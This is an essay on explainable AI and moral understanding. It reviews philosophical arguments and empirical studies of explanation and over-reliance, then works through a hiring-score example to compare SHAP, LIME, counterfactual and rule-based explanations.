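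Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people get their own reasons wrong but denies that people and software are equally opaque. In one experiment he discusses, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly gave them the other picture and asked them to justify their choice. Most of them noticed nothing and sincerely defended a choice they had not made. But when they later saw the same two pictures again, they kept choosing the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, many people still held the switched opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

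Peters infers that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it. If a recruiter says he rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires somebody with even less, people will criticise him, so he tends to make experience count from then on. A post hoc explanation has no such effect on the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation program cites the prisoner's age, which is correlated with ethnicity. The explanation will stay false until a programmer notices and corrects the mismatch.

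This difference is real, but it helps later applicants more than the person who asked. If the recruiter rejected her because of her accent but told her that she lacked experience, his future consistency will not make that explanation true. Peters also takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people usually follow their stated reasons in later decisions. This is weak evidence in hiring, because a rejected applicant sees only her own case. His argument is stronger for judges and doctors, whose colleagues see many of their decisions. Peters knows of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

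### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a system they cannot explain if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Accuracy alone does not meet this standard. They also argue that post hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot, whereas the moral assessment of a decision depends on normative reasons. They favour interpretable models where feasible, but doubt that such models can replace complex ones for data such as images or health records.

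Babic and colleagues consider explanation neither necessary nor sufficient for using AI ethically. If a hospital uses an opaque model to predict when patients will die, one important question is whether to tell a patient the prediction, since it may disrupt the rest of her life. Explaining how the model reached the prediction would not remove that worry. If an opaque model allocates scarce donor organs, people need to know whether the resulting pattern of who gets an organ is morally acceptable, and they think only moral reasons can show this.

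They use another example to show that understanding does not guarantee trust. In it, a simple, transparent program manages the queue for organs. The program weighs all the right factors, but it also reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less.

These examples show that an explanation cannot replace a justification, but they are less convincing as evidence that people can do without explanations. If a model predicts that a patient will die within six months, she might want to know whether the prediction reflects the treatment she started last week, because the answer would affect how much weight she should give it. The sports car example even supports the case for understanding, since people discover that the program is unfair by understanding it. If it had been opaque, few auditors would have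 thought to compare patients by the colour of their cars.

Babic and colleagues compare the review of an AI decision with an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not normally investigate what actually motivated him, though evidence of a bribe would be relevant. But a trial judge writes his own reasons and, if Peters is right, will tend to follow them in later cases. When hospital staff write a justification for a ranking that software produced, their reasons may be excellent but have no influence on how the software ranks the next patient.

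People can sometimes judge a decision from its results alone. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of a hundred people waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The software puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Even without examining the model, people can see that this order is hard to justify. Babic and colleagues consider one defence, that a lottery produced the order, since a fair procedure might excuse an unequal result. A lottery would produce this split only about once in 10²⁹ draws, but people would have to know how the software worked to accept or reject the defence for certain.

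Most cases are less extreme, including another of their examples. During a flu outbreak, a health service decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The policy may still be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the service's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. To judge whether the policy is justified, people must know which measure determined the decisions and what it overlooks, which is much of what Khalili means by qualitative understanding.

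Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. On this definition, a justification that gives nobody any understanding fails. They differ from defenders of transparency in wanting people to understand the merits of the decision rather than the workings of the model.

### Accurate advice and the people who receive it

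Buijsman replies to the critics that, even if only outcomes matter, we cannot judge how good they will be from an AI system's accuracy alone, because they also depend on the people who use it. In high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system helps only if that person follows it when it is right, and ideally overrules it when it is wrong. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) make a similar point in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They respond to writers who call the preference for interpretable models in medicine a "lethal prejudice", and argue that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice.

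Buijsman supports his reply with experiments, most from 2019 to 2024. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice of a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answer. They earned extra money for correct answers. In the group that received advice without explanations, 55.5 per cent of answers were correct before the advice and 53.9 per cent after. When the system disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

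Stubbornness explains why the participants didn't improve, but not why they did slightly worse. To do worse, they must have abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. If the advice they saw was right 86 per cent of the time, they must have followed bad advice far more readily than good advice. But the researchers may have chosen reviews on which the system made more mistakes than usual, which would make the result weaker evidence about what happens when people receive accurate advice.

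A 2022 study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua is closer to the case of the project manager. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped checking. Experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves. Their experience improved their results when the AI was poor but worsened them when it was good, especially when its predictions were perfect.

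Telling people how accurate a system is does not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when they believed it was 95 per cent accurate, and still agreed 75 per cent of the time when they believed it was 60 per cent accurate. In a 2023 experiment with 758 business consultants, GPT-4 improved individual performance on product innovation by 40 per cent. On a business problem where GPT-4 missed some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of consultants who worked without it. Brief training increased the loss from 16 per cent to 29 per cent.

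Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so they may no longer fail on that business problem. Stronger models won't necessarily help people notice the remaining mistakes, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study paid less attention when the advice was better. But if a system becomes accurate enough, people who follow it inattentively may still get better results than careful people working alone. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

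The experiments described so far show that people use accurate advice badly, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference to reliance or performance. He argues, however, that these explanations also failed to make people better at predicting what the system would do, so the studies are weak evidence about the effects of real understanding. This is a reasonable reading, but it means his case depends on a few results that are more encouraging.

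In 2024 Spatola had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave one group only answers and another group answers with explanations. The group that saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and relied on it just as much when its answers became less accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced over-reliance and improved performance with explanations designed to make the AI's output easier to check. An explanation of a puzzle can help someone check the answer even if the chatbot reached it in a different way. These findings therefore support giving people reasons they can test for themselves more than revealing how a model works. Babic and colleagues could welcome giving people such reasons.

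Buijsman also argues that explanations help organisations correct mistakes later, partly because people cannot contest reasons they do not know, a point Vredenburgh also makes. Developers can sometimes diagnose a fault from the errors alone, as when Tesla's software slowed cars down because it mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Subtler faults are harder to trace this way, but Buijsman concedes that expecting explanations to lead to precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a network other than retraining it.

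### Explaining the decision but not the system

A strict requirement to explain complex models would rule them out of every high-stakes decision if people cannot yet explain them well enough. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, avoids a general ban by applying the requirement to decisions instead of to the systems making them. But he concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that needs an explanation, such as the refusal of a loan. He adds that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that these people could write those considerations into an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues answer that people may know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each one. A law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, and still need data to find the best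 way to combine them. Even so, the result could be a formula short enough for applicants to read.

Buijsman is more permissive. He thinks that the people responsible must be able to explain the final decision, but that an opaque system may help them reach it. He would avoid systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, such as a recommendation to reject an applicant, because these reduce the person in charge to checking the machine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplainable medical AI.

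Buijsman describes three arrangements he considers acceptable. In the first, a hospital system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help to decide between them, but does not indicate whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors can then explain their diagnosis entirely by the test results. In the second, a Swedish breast cancer screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a woman went for further tests if either raised a concern. In the third, a health insurer lets software approve claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee who assesses them without AI, so every rejected claimant can get an explanation from a person.

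These arrangements do not remove opacity completely. If only the AI system flags a scan, nobody may be able to tell the woman why she has to come back, although the further tests should give her an answer she can understand. The hospital system could also influence a diagnosis by failing to suggest a test, and the doctors might never notice.

The insurer's arrangement would be hard to copy in hiring. Paying one valid claim automatically takes nothing from the next claimant, but every applicant whom the software sends straight to interview takes a place that somebody else wanted. A recruiter who read the remaining applications without AI could explain why he preferred one to another, but not why so few places were left. The hospital system suggests a better role for the company's software. It could tell the recruiter what to find out about each applicant, such as why she spent two years out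 of work, and leave him to judge the answer.

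## Why being given reasons is not yet understanding

The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man called Peter who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but can spot only flagrant cases on his own. When women he knows call a man sexist and explain why, he sometimes sees what they mean, but he can't apply the word to the next, subtler case. A recruiter could be in the same position. Suppose a colleague tells him it is unfair to count two years of caring for a sick parent against an applicant. He agrees and puts her back on the list. The next morning he turns down a man because of an eighteen-month employment gap for cancer treatment.

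### What Peter lacks

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses Peter as part of a puzzle about relying on other people's moral judgments. Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take her word that eating them is wrong without thinking further. Yet if she is reliable, believing her would give us knowledge, so it is hard to see what we would lose by doing so.

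Hills answers that we would lack moral understanding. On her account, a person understands why an act is wrong if she correctly judges that it is wrong and what makes it wrong, and has six abilities. She can follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong, and she can give one in her own words. She can conclude that the act is wrong from the facts that make it wrong, and she can identify those facts if she knows only that it is wrong. She can also make both inferences about a similar case where the facts differ slightly. The recruiter may have the first four abilities, but he failed with the cancer patient because he lacks at least one of the last two. Hills thinks people usually have to develop such abilities through practice, as they learn to swim, so nobody can pass them on just by stating a reason.

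Understanding also affects the moral worth of what people do. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills still accepts that people with poor judgement should sometimes do as they are told, and Jones thinks Peter should have believed the women. A recruiter like Peter might treat applicants more fairly by following a rule to always ignore gaps than by applying an explanation he only partly understands.

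Paulina Sliwa disagrees with much of this. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. A recruiter who once nursed her own father might see immediately that the gap should not count, and see the same in new cases, without being able to give an argument. Sliwa's view allows that she understands the matter very well, while on Hills's view she understands it only in part.

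Sliwa also doubts that relying on moral testimony is wrong. In one of her examples, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save the child. According to Hills, Sliwa thinks such cases are troubling because the person doesn't know something so basic, and that asking is a sensible way to find out.

Sliwa's ability might be enough for a recruiter who decides alone. But an applicant who appeals, or a recruiter whose manager asks why he ignored the ranking, has to convince somebody else, and so also needs some of the abilities on Hills's list.

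### From knowing why to knowing what to do

A person can have every ability on Hills's list and still miss something important. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, introduces Nutro, a selfish nutritionist whose partner is ill. Nutro knows that she ate undercooked chicken and can explain in detail how it made her sick. But he can't reason from her illness to what it means for him, and he doesn't treat it as a reason to look after her.

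Her illness is not itself a moral fact, so Dishaw adds a second case. A hedge fund manager considers buying the rights to a medicine and raising its price enormously. He can explain that this would be wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine, but he doesn't see why that should stop him.

Dishaw compares the manager with another, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to temptation. The second manager fails only in motivation, whereas the first never reaches that conclusion. Dishaw uses this difference to answer the objection that the first manager understands perfectly well and doesn't care. People may disagree about whether to call the first manager's failing a lack of understanding, but a better explanation of why the price rise is wrong would not fix it. A recruiter would have the same failing if he agreed that the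 software had treated the applicant unfairly and then rejected her because her score was below the cutoff.

Dishaw suggests that a person understands how a consideration bears on what to do only if the consideration is true and she is aware of it, regards it as important and is disposed to use it well when she deliberates. She needn't be able to explain why it is a reason. Someone who remembers that she promised to help a friend move house can understand what this means for her plans without any theory of why promises are binding.

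A person may understand a moral decision and still reach the wrong conclusion. Anna, a journalist about to travel to a war zone, decides to lie to her family so that they won't worry. Dishaw stipulates that she should have told them the truth. Even so, she understood a good deal, because she saw that lying counted against her choice and sparing her family worry counted for it. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who makes the wrong choice in a hard case may understand it better than a colleague who makes the right one by following the ranking.

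### When telling someone is enough

Sometimes a single sentence does convey moral understanding. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* gives the example of Sascha, who believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives matter more than his pleasure. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him he shouldn't, because they are really smart. Sascha now understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish, because he already had the moral reason and lacked only a fact about the animal.

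Boyd calls testimony cooperative when what the hearer already grasps plays a significant part in what he learns from it. On his account, a speaker can give a hearer moral understanding by telling him that something is so and why, provided the hearer trusts the speaker and already grasps the reasons for something closely related. Sascha's reasons would not help him see why he should adopt a pet instead of buying one from a breeder.

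The same explanation can therefore give understanding to one recruiter and only information to another. Suppose both learn that the software took thirty points off for the employment gap. The first has long thought it unfair to penalise carers and simply didn't know that the software did so. She is in Sascha's position. The second is more like Peter and has learned only a fact about the software.

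Boyd also holds that this kind of understanding depends on continued trust. In another of his examples, Sarah, a girl who knows why she shouldn't hit her sister, learns from her mother that hitting her brother is just as wrong. Boyd thinks that if she stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would no longer understand this. That seems doubtful, because Sarah can see for herself that her brother is crying. Boyd's claim is much more plausible for the recruiters, who can't see for themselves what the software did. If the thirty points were really for something else, neither recruiter ever understood the score.

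### From the weather to hiring software

Hills, Dishaw and Boyd write about understanding moral matters. Khalili's notion of qualitative understanding also includes a grasp of the software. He adapts a criterion from Henk de Regt, which says that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

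One of de Regt's examples is weather forecasting. Computer simulations predict the weather with calculations too complex to follow easily, so meteorologists have developed a simpler picture called "PV thinking". It is based on potential vorticity, a quantity that combines the spin of the air with how it is layered. PV thinking gives meteorologists a qualitative grasp of how the weather behaves that they would not get from the simulation's figures alone.

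This kind of understanding requires more than knowing a cause. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez quotes de Regt's example of a student who correctly answers that increased carbon dioxide in the atmosphere causes global warming. She doesn't understand why the warming happens until she can connect it to the carbon dioxide, which requires a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. An applicant who knows only that her employment gap lowered her score is in much the same position.

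De Regt claims only that his theory applies to the natural sciences. Khalili acknowledges this and borrows mainly the idea that understanding can be qualitative. People might understand an AI system in this way by reasoning about causes, looking at a diagram or comparing the system with one they already understand, and they may use technical terms. Developers need a qualitative sense of how the system produces its outputs. Khalili says users need to understand how the system will affect their actions and plans, including the morally relevant consequences of using it.

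De Regt and Khalili use the word "consequences" differently. De Regt means what follows from a theory, while Khalili, when he writes about users, mostly means how using a system affects people's lives. Someone can understand either without the other. A meteorologist may be able to tell what her theory implies about a storm without knowing what farmers do with the forecast. A job applicant may know that the software will send one person in fifty to interview, that she will hear within a week, and that a rejection would mean moving back in with her parents. She then has a qualitative account of the consequences of using the software, but does not know why it ranked her where it did.

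Khalili's proposal works better if it requires both understanding in de Regt's sense and an understanding of the effects of using the system. His own questions about recruitment require both, since he wants people to be able to ask which characteristics the system weights most heavily and whether those weights suit the job. Understanding in de Regt's sense would let the applicant tell roughly how the software would treat somebody with a shorter gap. Understanding the effects of its use would let the recruiter notice that carers had almost disappeared from his shortlists. The applicant and the recruiter would also have to judge whether this was fair. De Regt's criterion doesn't help with that, because it describes understanding in sciences such as meteorology, where questions of fairness don't arise.

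### Explanations for Amy and Frank

Khalili illustrates the explanations he has in mind with examples written for the dating system Amy and Frank use in *Black Mirror*. In the first, the system tells a user that she and her partner share no goals about where to live, how to spend their spare time or how many children to have. It adds that similar couples have not settled such disagreements amicably, so the relationship will probably not last long. In the second, the system tells a user that the couple match in their physical characteristics, ways of solving conflicts, sexual expectations and plans. It adds that similar couples have been happy for years, and "for this reason, you should stay in this relationship."

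Both explanations are much more useful than being told that everything happens for a reason. Amy could check the claims about children and housing against what she knows of Frank, and decide whether the disagreements worry her. But apart from the advice to stay, the explanations contain only predictions and the factors behind them, and the advice does not follow from the prediction. Amy might have good reason to leave a man who treats his employees cruelly, even if couples like them usually last, or to stay with a man she expects to lose soon.

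A third explanation comes closer to moral matters by advising Amy to ask whether she has a realistic plan for growing together with her partner, allows him the freedom to do things she dislikes, and respects his family. These are good questions, but someone who knew nothing about the dating system could ask them, and they would be just as good if the system had matched people by star sign. They help Amy think about her relationship more than they help her understand the system's decision.

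For recruitment, Khalili describes what applicants want to know but gives no sample explanation. They want to know which parts of their CVs raise or lower their chances, and whether the system justly selects the most qualified candidates. A feature attribution might show them how their CVs affect their chances, but they could not judge from a list of weights alone whether the selection is just. They would also need to know what the job requires and which ways of choosing people for it would be unfair.

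Khalili could reply that an explanation need not contain moral judgements, because the user can supply them. This would be a case of Boyd's cooperative testimony, and a reasonable division of labour. But then the explanation has to include the facts to which the user can apply his moral knowledge. "Employment gap: 24 months" gives a recruiter very few of these facts. He could judge the case much better if he also learned that the software treats all gaps alike and has no information about why people stopped working.

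### Beliefs, tools and idealisations

Khalili presents his proposal as an alternative to explanations that treat software as if it had beliefs and desires. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends such explanations using Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. It is much easier to guess a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its code. Similarly, we could treat a parole model as believing that prisoners with many past offences are dangerous and aiming to give each prisoner an accurate risk score.

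Zerilli thinks such an explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision is justified, provided it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. He maintains, as he did in earlier work with colleagues, that people seldom also need to know the system's inner workings.

Khalili objects that many useful explanations, such as the insurer's remark about driving at night, don't mention beliefs. Zerilli accepts that explanations can also work without mentioning beliefs if they are brief and predictive, so their views are closer than Khalili suggests.

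A bigger problem is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misidentify what the model used. Zerilli imagines a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but never uses race itself. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, he says, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It might alert people to a real injustice. But a lawyer who relied on it and demanded that the developers remove race from the model would find that the model had never used it. She should have asked whether the police had arrested some groups more readily than others.

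Zerilli also concedes that his explanations help only people who already know the standards of the relevant field. In his example, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That reason is easy to judge, since everybody knows that snow is not part of a wolf. Whether an employment gap is relevant to managing projects is much more contentious. Sometimes nobody has the required knowledge. If a system relies on a correlation that existing research cannot explain, Zerilli says, people may know the system's reason and still be unable to judge it.

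In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that researchers should stop debating what counts as an explanation and ask what gives people understanding. Philosophers of science traditionally require explanations to be true, a requirement he thinks cannot be met for the individual decisions of many opaque models. Simplified models that are not strictly true can still provide understanding. In his later work, Páez describes understanding as success in using what one knows. People show that they understand a system when they can tell what would have happened if things had been different, or when they can repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it.

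Páez finds most counterfactual explanations of single decisions disappointing by this standard. People can learn from them how to change the result, but not why the change would work, and many are built on the assumption that each input can vary while the others stay the same. The applicant could hardly have had two more years of experience without a shorter gap. Páez prefers a simple substitute for the whole model, such as a short decision tree, in which people can follow the branches to other results.

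Other people can observe whether someone successfully uses a system, and this is a good test of whether that person grasps how the system behaves. It doesn't test moral understanding. Dishaw's hedge fund manager would probably be excellent at profiting from hiring software. An applicant who learned to disguise her gap would also have mastered the software, even if she still believed she deserved to lose points for the gap.

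Some object that simplified substitutes offer only the illusion of understanding because they are imperfect copies of the original model. Fleisher replies that scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules do not interact, and one model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Such false assumptions make a model simple enough to grasp. They can also make it obvious which factors hardly matter, and leave out real influences that would hide the pattern a scientist is interested in. Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications have the same benefits. For example, when LIME greys out most of a photograph, it shows a developer which parts made no important difference to the classification.

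This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a simplified explanation can never give real understanding. But physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, whereas a recruiter doesn't know this about LIME. A factor can also matter a great deal morally even if it barely changes the score. If a pregnancy lowered an applicant's score by one point out of a hundred, a list of the five most important factors would probably leave it out, even though the recruiter would have good reason to want to know about it.

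Fleisher's standard is that organisations owe the people they reject true reasons that those people can understand. A simplified explanation could still meet this standard if it identified the decisive factors correctly and simplified only the rest. But Fleisher acknowledged in 2022 that explanation methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and that successful uses might be fairly rare.

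### Understanding a decision and coming to terms with it

Someone may understand a decision well and still be unable to come to terms with it. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the emotional and psychological pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of an event in one's life. Drawing on psychological research, they say that people compare what happened to them with what they expected. When the two conflict, people can revise their view of the event or their expectations, and the harm arises when neither works.

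In one example, a company rejects a very highly qualified applicant and can tell him only that its system weighs a massive number of data points. In another, a bank refuses a business owner a loan and sends her an "AI Decision Report" in a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. Better explanations could help both. In a different version of the second example, the bank manager invites the owner to a meeting, goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other ways to borrow. The owner may leave feeling that the bank has treated her with respect, even though she still has no loan.

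Other cases would remain painful even if the system were completely transparent. A self-driving car calculates that stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing would probably cause a pile-up behind it, so it hits him. He may later learn why it did so and still be unable to accept that it made that calculation about him. The rejected project manager might know how many points her two years at home had cost her, and find this harder to live with than an unexplained rejection.

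Rebera and colleagues rely mainly on invented cases. They also cite research on relatives of murder victims, whose grief lasted longer when the justice system limited their access to information. It is unclear how often rejected applicants or borrowers suffer comparable harm.

People can also come to terms with a decision without understanding it. Rebera and colleagues say that when a person tries to make sense of an event, the truth of her account matters less than whether it is coherent and fits her wider view of the world. They add that the business owner might be reconciled to the refusal even if the bank's criteria were unfair. A courteous manager could therefore talk her out of a justified complaint without lying to her. Her relief would be welcome, but it would not show that she understood the decision.

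### What someone who understands can do

Better evidence would come from what a person can do after receiving an explanation. Anna's case suggests that it is worth asking people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, since someone can understand much of a hard case and still get it wrong. In the hiring example, a recruiter or applicant who understood the decision, including its moral side, would be able to:

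- explain in her own words which factors made the most difference to the score;
- predict roughly, without calculating, how the software would treat someone with a shorter gap or more experience;
- describe what using the software does to people, such as keeping carers out of interviews;
- distinguish a factor that lowered the score from a good reason for rejecting someone;
- judge new cases, such as a gap for cancer treatment or for two years of travelling, and say whether the same objection applies;
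- use all this in deciding what to do, whether that means setting the score aside, appealing or applying elsewhere.

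## What each form of explanation can say: a worked example

Suppose the company's scoring software is a formula short enough to print on the rejection letter:

Score = 20 + 4 × years of experience + 0.3 × test mark − 15 if there is a career gap

Applicants need 60 points for an interview. The rejected project manager has six years of experience, a test mark of 70 and a gap, so she scores 20 + 24 + 21 − 15 = 50. The average applicant has five years of experience and a mark of 60, and one applicant in five has a gap, so the average score is 20 + 20 + 18 − 3 = 55.

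In this example, anyone can check an explanation against the formula. With a large neural network, people often can't tell whether an explanation is right, because they have no better account to compare it with.

### Reading the scorecard

The applicant can see from the formula that she lost 15 points for the gap and missed the interview by 10. She can also work out that a gap cancels out 50 marks in the test, or almost four years of experience.

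She can predict how the company would treat other people too. Somebody with her experience and mark but a gap of only three months would also score 50, because the formula ignores how long a gap lasted. By de Regt's standard, she understands the scorecard very well. She still doesn't know why the company takes off 15 points, or whether it should.

### Dividing up the score

If the company kept the formula secret, it could send her a feature attribution instead. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide the gains or costs of a joint venture. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, her ride costs $10 and Bob adds $10 by joining her. If Bob calls it, his ride costs $15 and Alice adds only $5. Each pays the average of what they add in the two cases, so Alice pays $7.50 and Bob $12.50.

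SHAP treats the applicant's details like the passengers. It starts from the average score of 55 and puts in her details one at a time:

- Her experience is one year above average, which adds 4 points.
- Her mark is ten above average, which adds 3.
- Her gap takes off 12, because the average already includes a deduction of 3 for other people's gaps.

The three shares add up to −5, the difference between her score and the average. The order in which the factors are considered doesn't change the shares with this formula, but it does when factors affect one another, and SHAP averages over all the orders.

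The gap lowers her score by 15 points according to the scorecard and by 12 according to SHAP. Both figures are right because the scorecard compares her score with what it would be without the gap, while SHAP compares it with the average applicant's score. If every applicant had a gap, SHAP would attribute zero points to hers, even though it would still lower her score by 15 points and lose her the interview.

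Another common method multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figure. It would give her +24 for experience, +21 for the test and −15 for the gap. A recruiter who saw only this list might think the gap mattered least, whereas the SHAP list puts it first, even though both are calculated correctly.

Data scientists often run into such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They also compared six methods on several kinds of data, including the records of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a system that rates the risk of reoffending. When they used a neural network trained on only seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked those facts in orders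 that tended to run in opposite directions. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with twenty facts about each person.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

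*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that the methods agree more. That may help a developer who wants a consistent signal while testing a model. But the applicant's three lists differ because they are based on different comparisons, and she would learn more from being told which comparison each one uses than from a model that produced three matching lists.

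### What would have changed the result

A program that produces counterfactual explanations usually searches for a small change that would reverse the decision. In this case there are several:

- Without the gap, she would have scored 65.
- With 8.5 years of experience, she would have scored exactly 60.
- With seven years of experience and a mark of 90, she would also have scored 60.

No test mark would have been enough by itself, since even 100 would have left her on 59.

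The explanations about experience and the test are the useful ones if she plans to apply again, but if she wants to complain, she needs the one about the gap, which she can't undo. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* finds that this conflict is general. People can plan only around things they can change, but complaints often concern things they can't, such as race or age, so no single counterfactual is likely to serve both purposes.

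The company could take advantage of this by writing that she would have got an interview with 8.5 years of experience and leaving out the gap. The letter would be true and would sound helpful. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports evidence that when several counterfactuals are available, it is easy to choose one that avoids sensitive attributes.

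Even a company that wanted to be open could struggle to send everything relevant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes a model that rejects a non-white woman and would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Testing each attribute separately would miss this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The paper therefore suggests letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The company would have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asked enough could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Our applicant would need to ask only one question, provided she already suspected the gap.

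A method called Anchors looks for a rule instead of a change. In her case, it could find that anyone with a gap and no more than six years of experience fails, whatever their test mark. The rule is useful because it also covers other people and she can apply it without arithmetic. It also shows her that working harder for the test would not have changed the result.

### A rule that changes at eight years

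Now suppose the company takes off points for a gap only when an applicant has less than eight years of experience. Our applicant has six, so she still scores 50.

LIME would explain her score by fitting a weighted sum to the model's scores for slightly altered copies of her application. If all the copies had between five and seven years of experience, LIME would recover the original formula exactly. It would give 4 points for each year, 0.3 for each mark and −15 for a gap, and all three weights would be correct for her.

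The recruiter might reuse this explanation for the next applicant, a man with nine years of experience, a mark of 50 and a gap. By LIME's formula he should score 20 + 36 + 15 − 15 = 56 and fail. But the model takes nothing off for his gap, so he scores 71. If he had asked for advice beforehand, the recruiter might have told him not to apply.

Babic and colleagues describe the general problem geometrically, as a straight line that can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. Widening the range of the copies wouldn't help. If half of them had eight or more years of experience, LIME would estimate the penalty for a gap at about 7.5 points, which is wrong for both applicants. A note that the explanation holds only below eight years would solve the problem, but its writer would have to know about the change at eight years.

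SHAP would not reveal the change either. Suppose one applicant in five has at least eight years of experience, and gaps are as common among them as among other applicants. The share for her gap would then shrink from −12 to −10.8, and the share for her experience would fall from +4 to +2.2. Nothing about her has changed, and her gap still lowers her score by 15 points. SHAP now assigns part of that penalty to her experience, because a gap would not count against her if she had worked longer. She would struggle to work this out from the new figures.

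Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of trouble is widespread. Their main theorem covers methods whose shares add up to the difference between a person's score and the average, and which give each factor the share it would get alone when the factors do not affect one another. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks, both have these properties.

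To see how the theorem works, suppose the applicant wants to know whether another year of experience would raise her score. SHAP gives her experience a share of +4, but that doesn't answer her question. Suppose a second company worries that experienced people will get bored, so it awards 24 points for six years and only 22 for seven. Its average applicant also gets 20 points for experience. She would get a share of +4 from both companies, although another year would raise her score at the first and lower it at the second.

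Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair always exists for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Suppose someone uses only the list to judge whether another year would help or hurt. In the worst case, her chance of being right when it would help and her chance of being right when it would hurt add up to no more than 100 per cent, so she could do as well by tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the lists mislead people in practice. It also doesn't apply to the original scorecard, because a list of shares gives the right answers about a simple weighted sum. The paper therefore also tests the lists on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, using them to predict what small changes would do. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only cases near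 the person sometimes did much better on tables of data, but they failed on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and seeing what the model does. This can take a lot of computing with complex models. They estimate that a test of whether a fairly smooth model responds to any of ten features would need about 20,000 trials to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a response. But our applicant needs only one trial to learn how much her gap counted against her.

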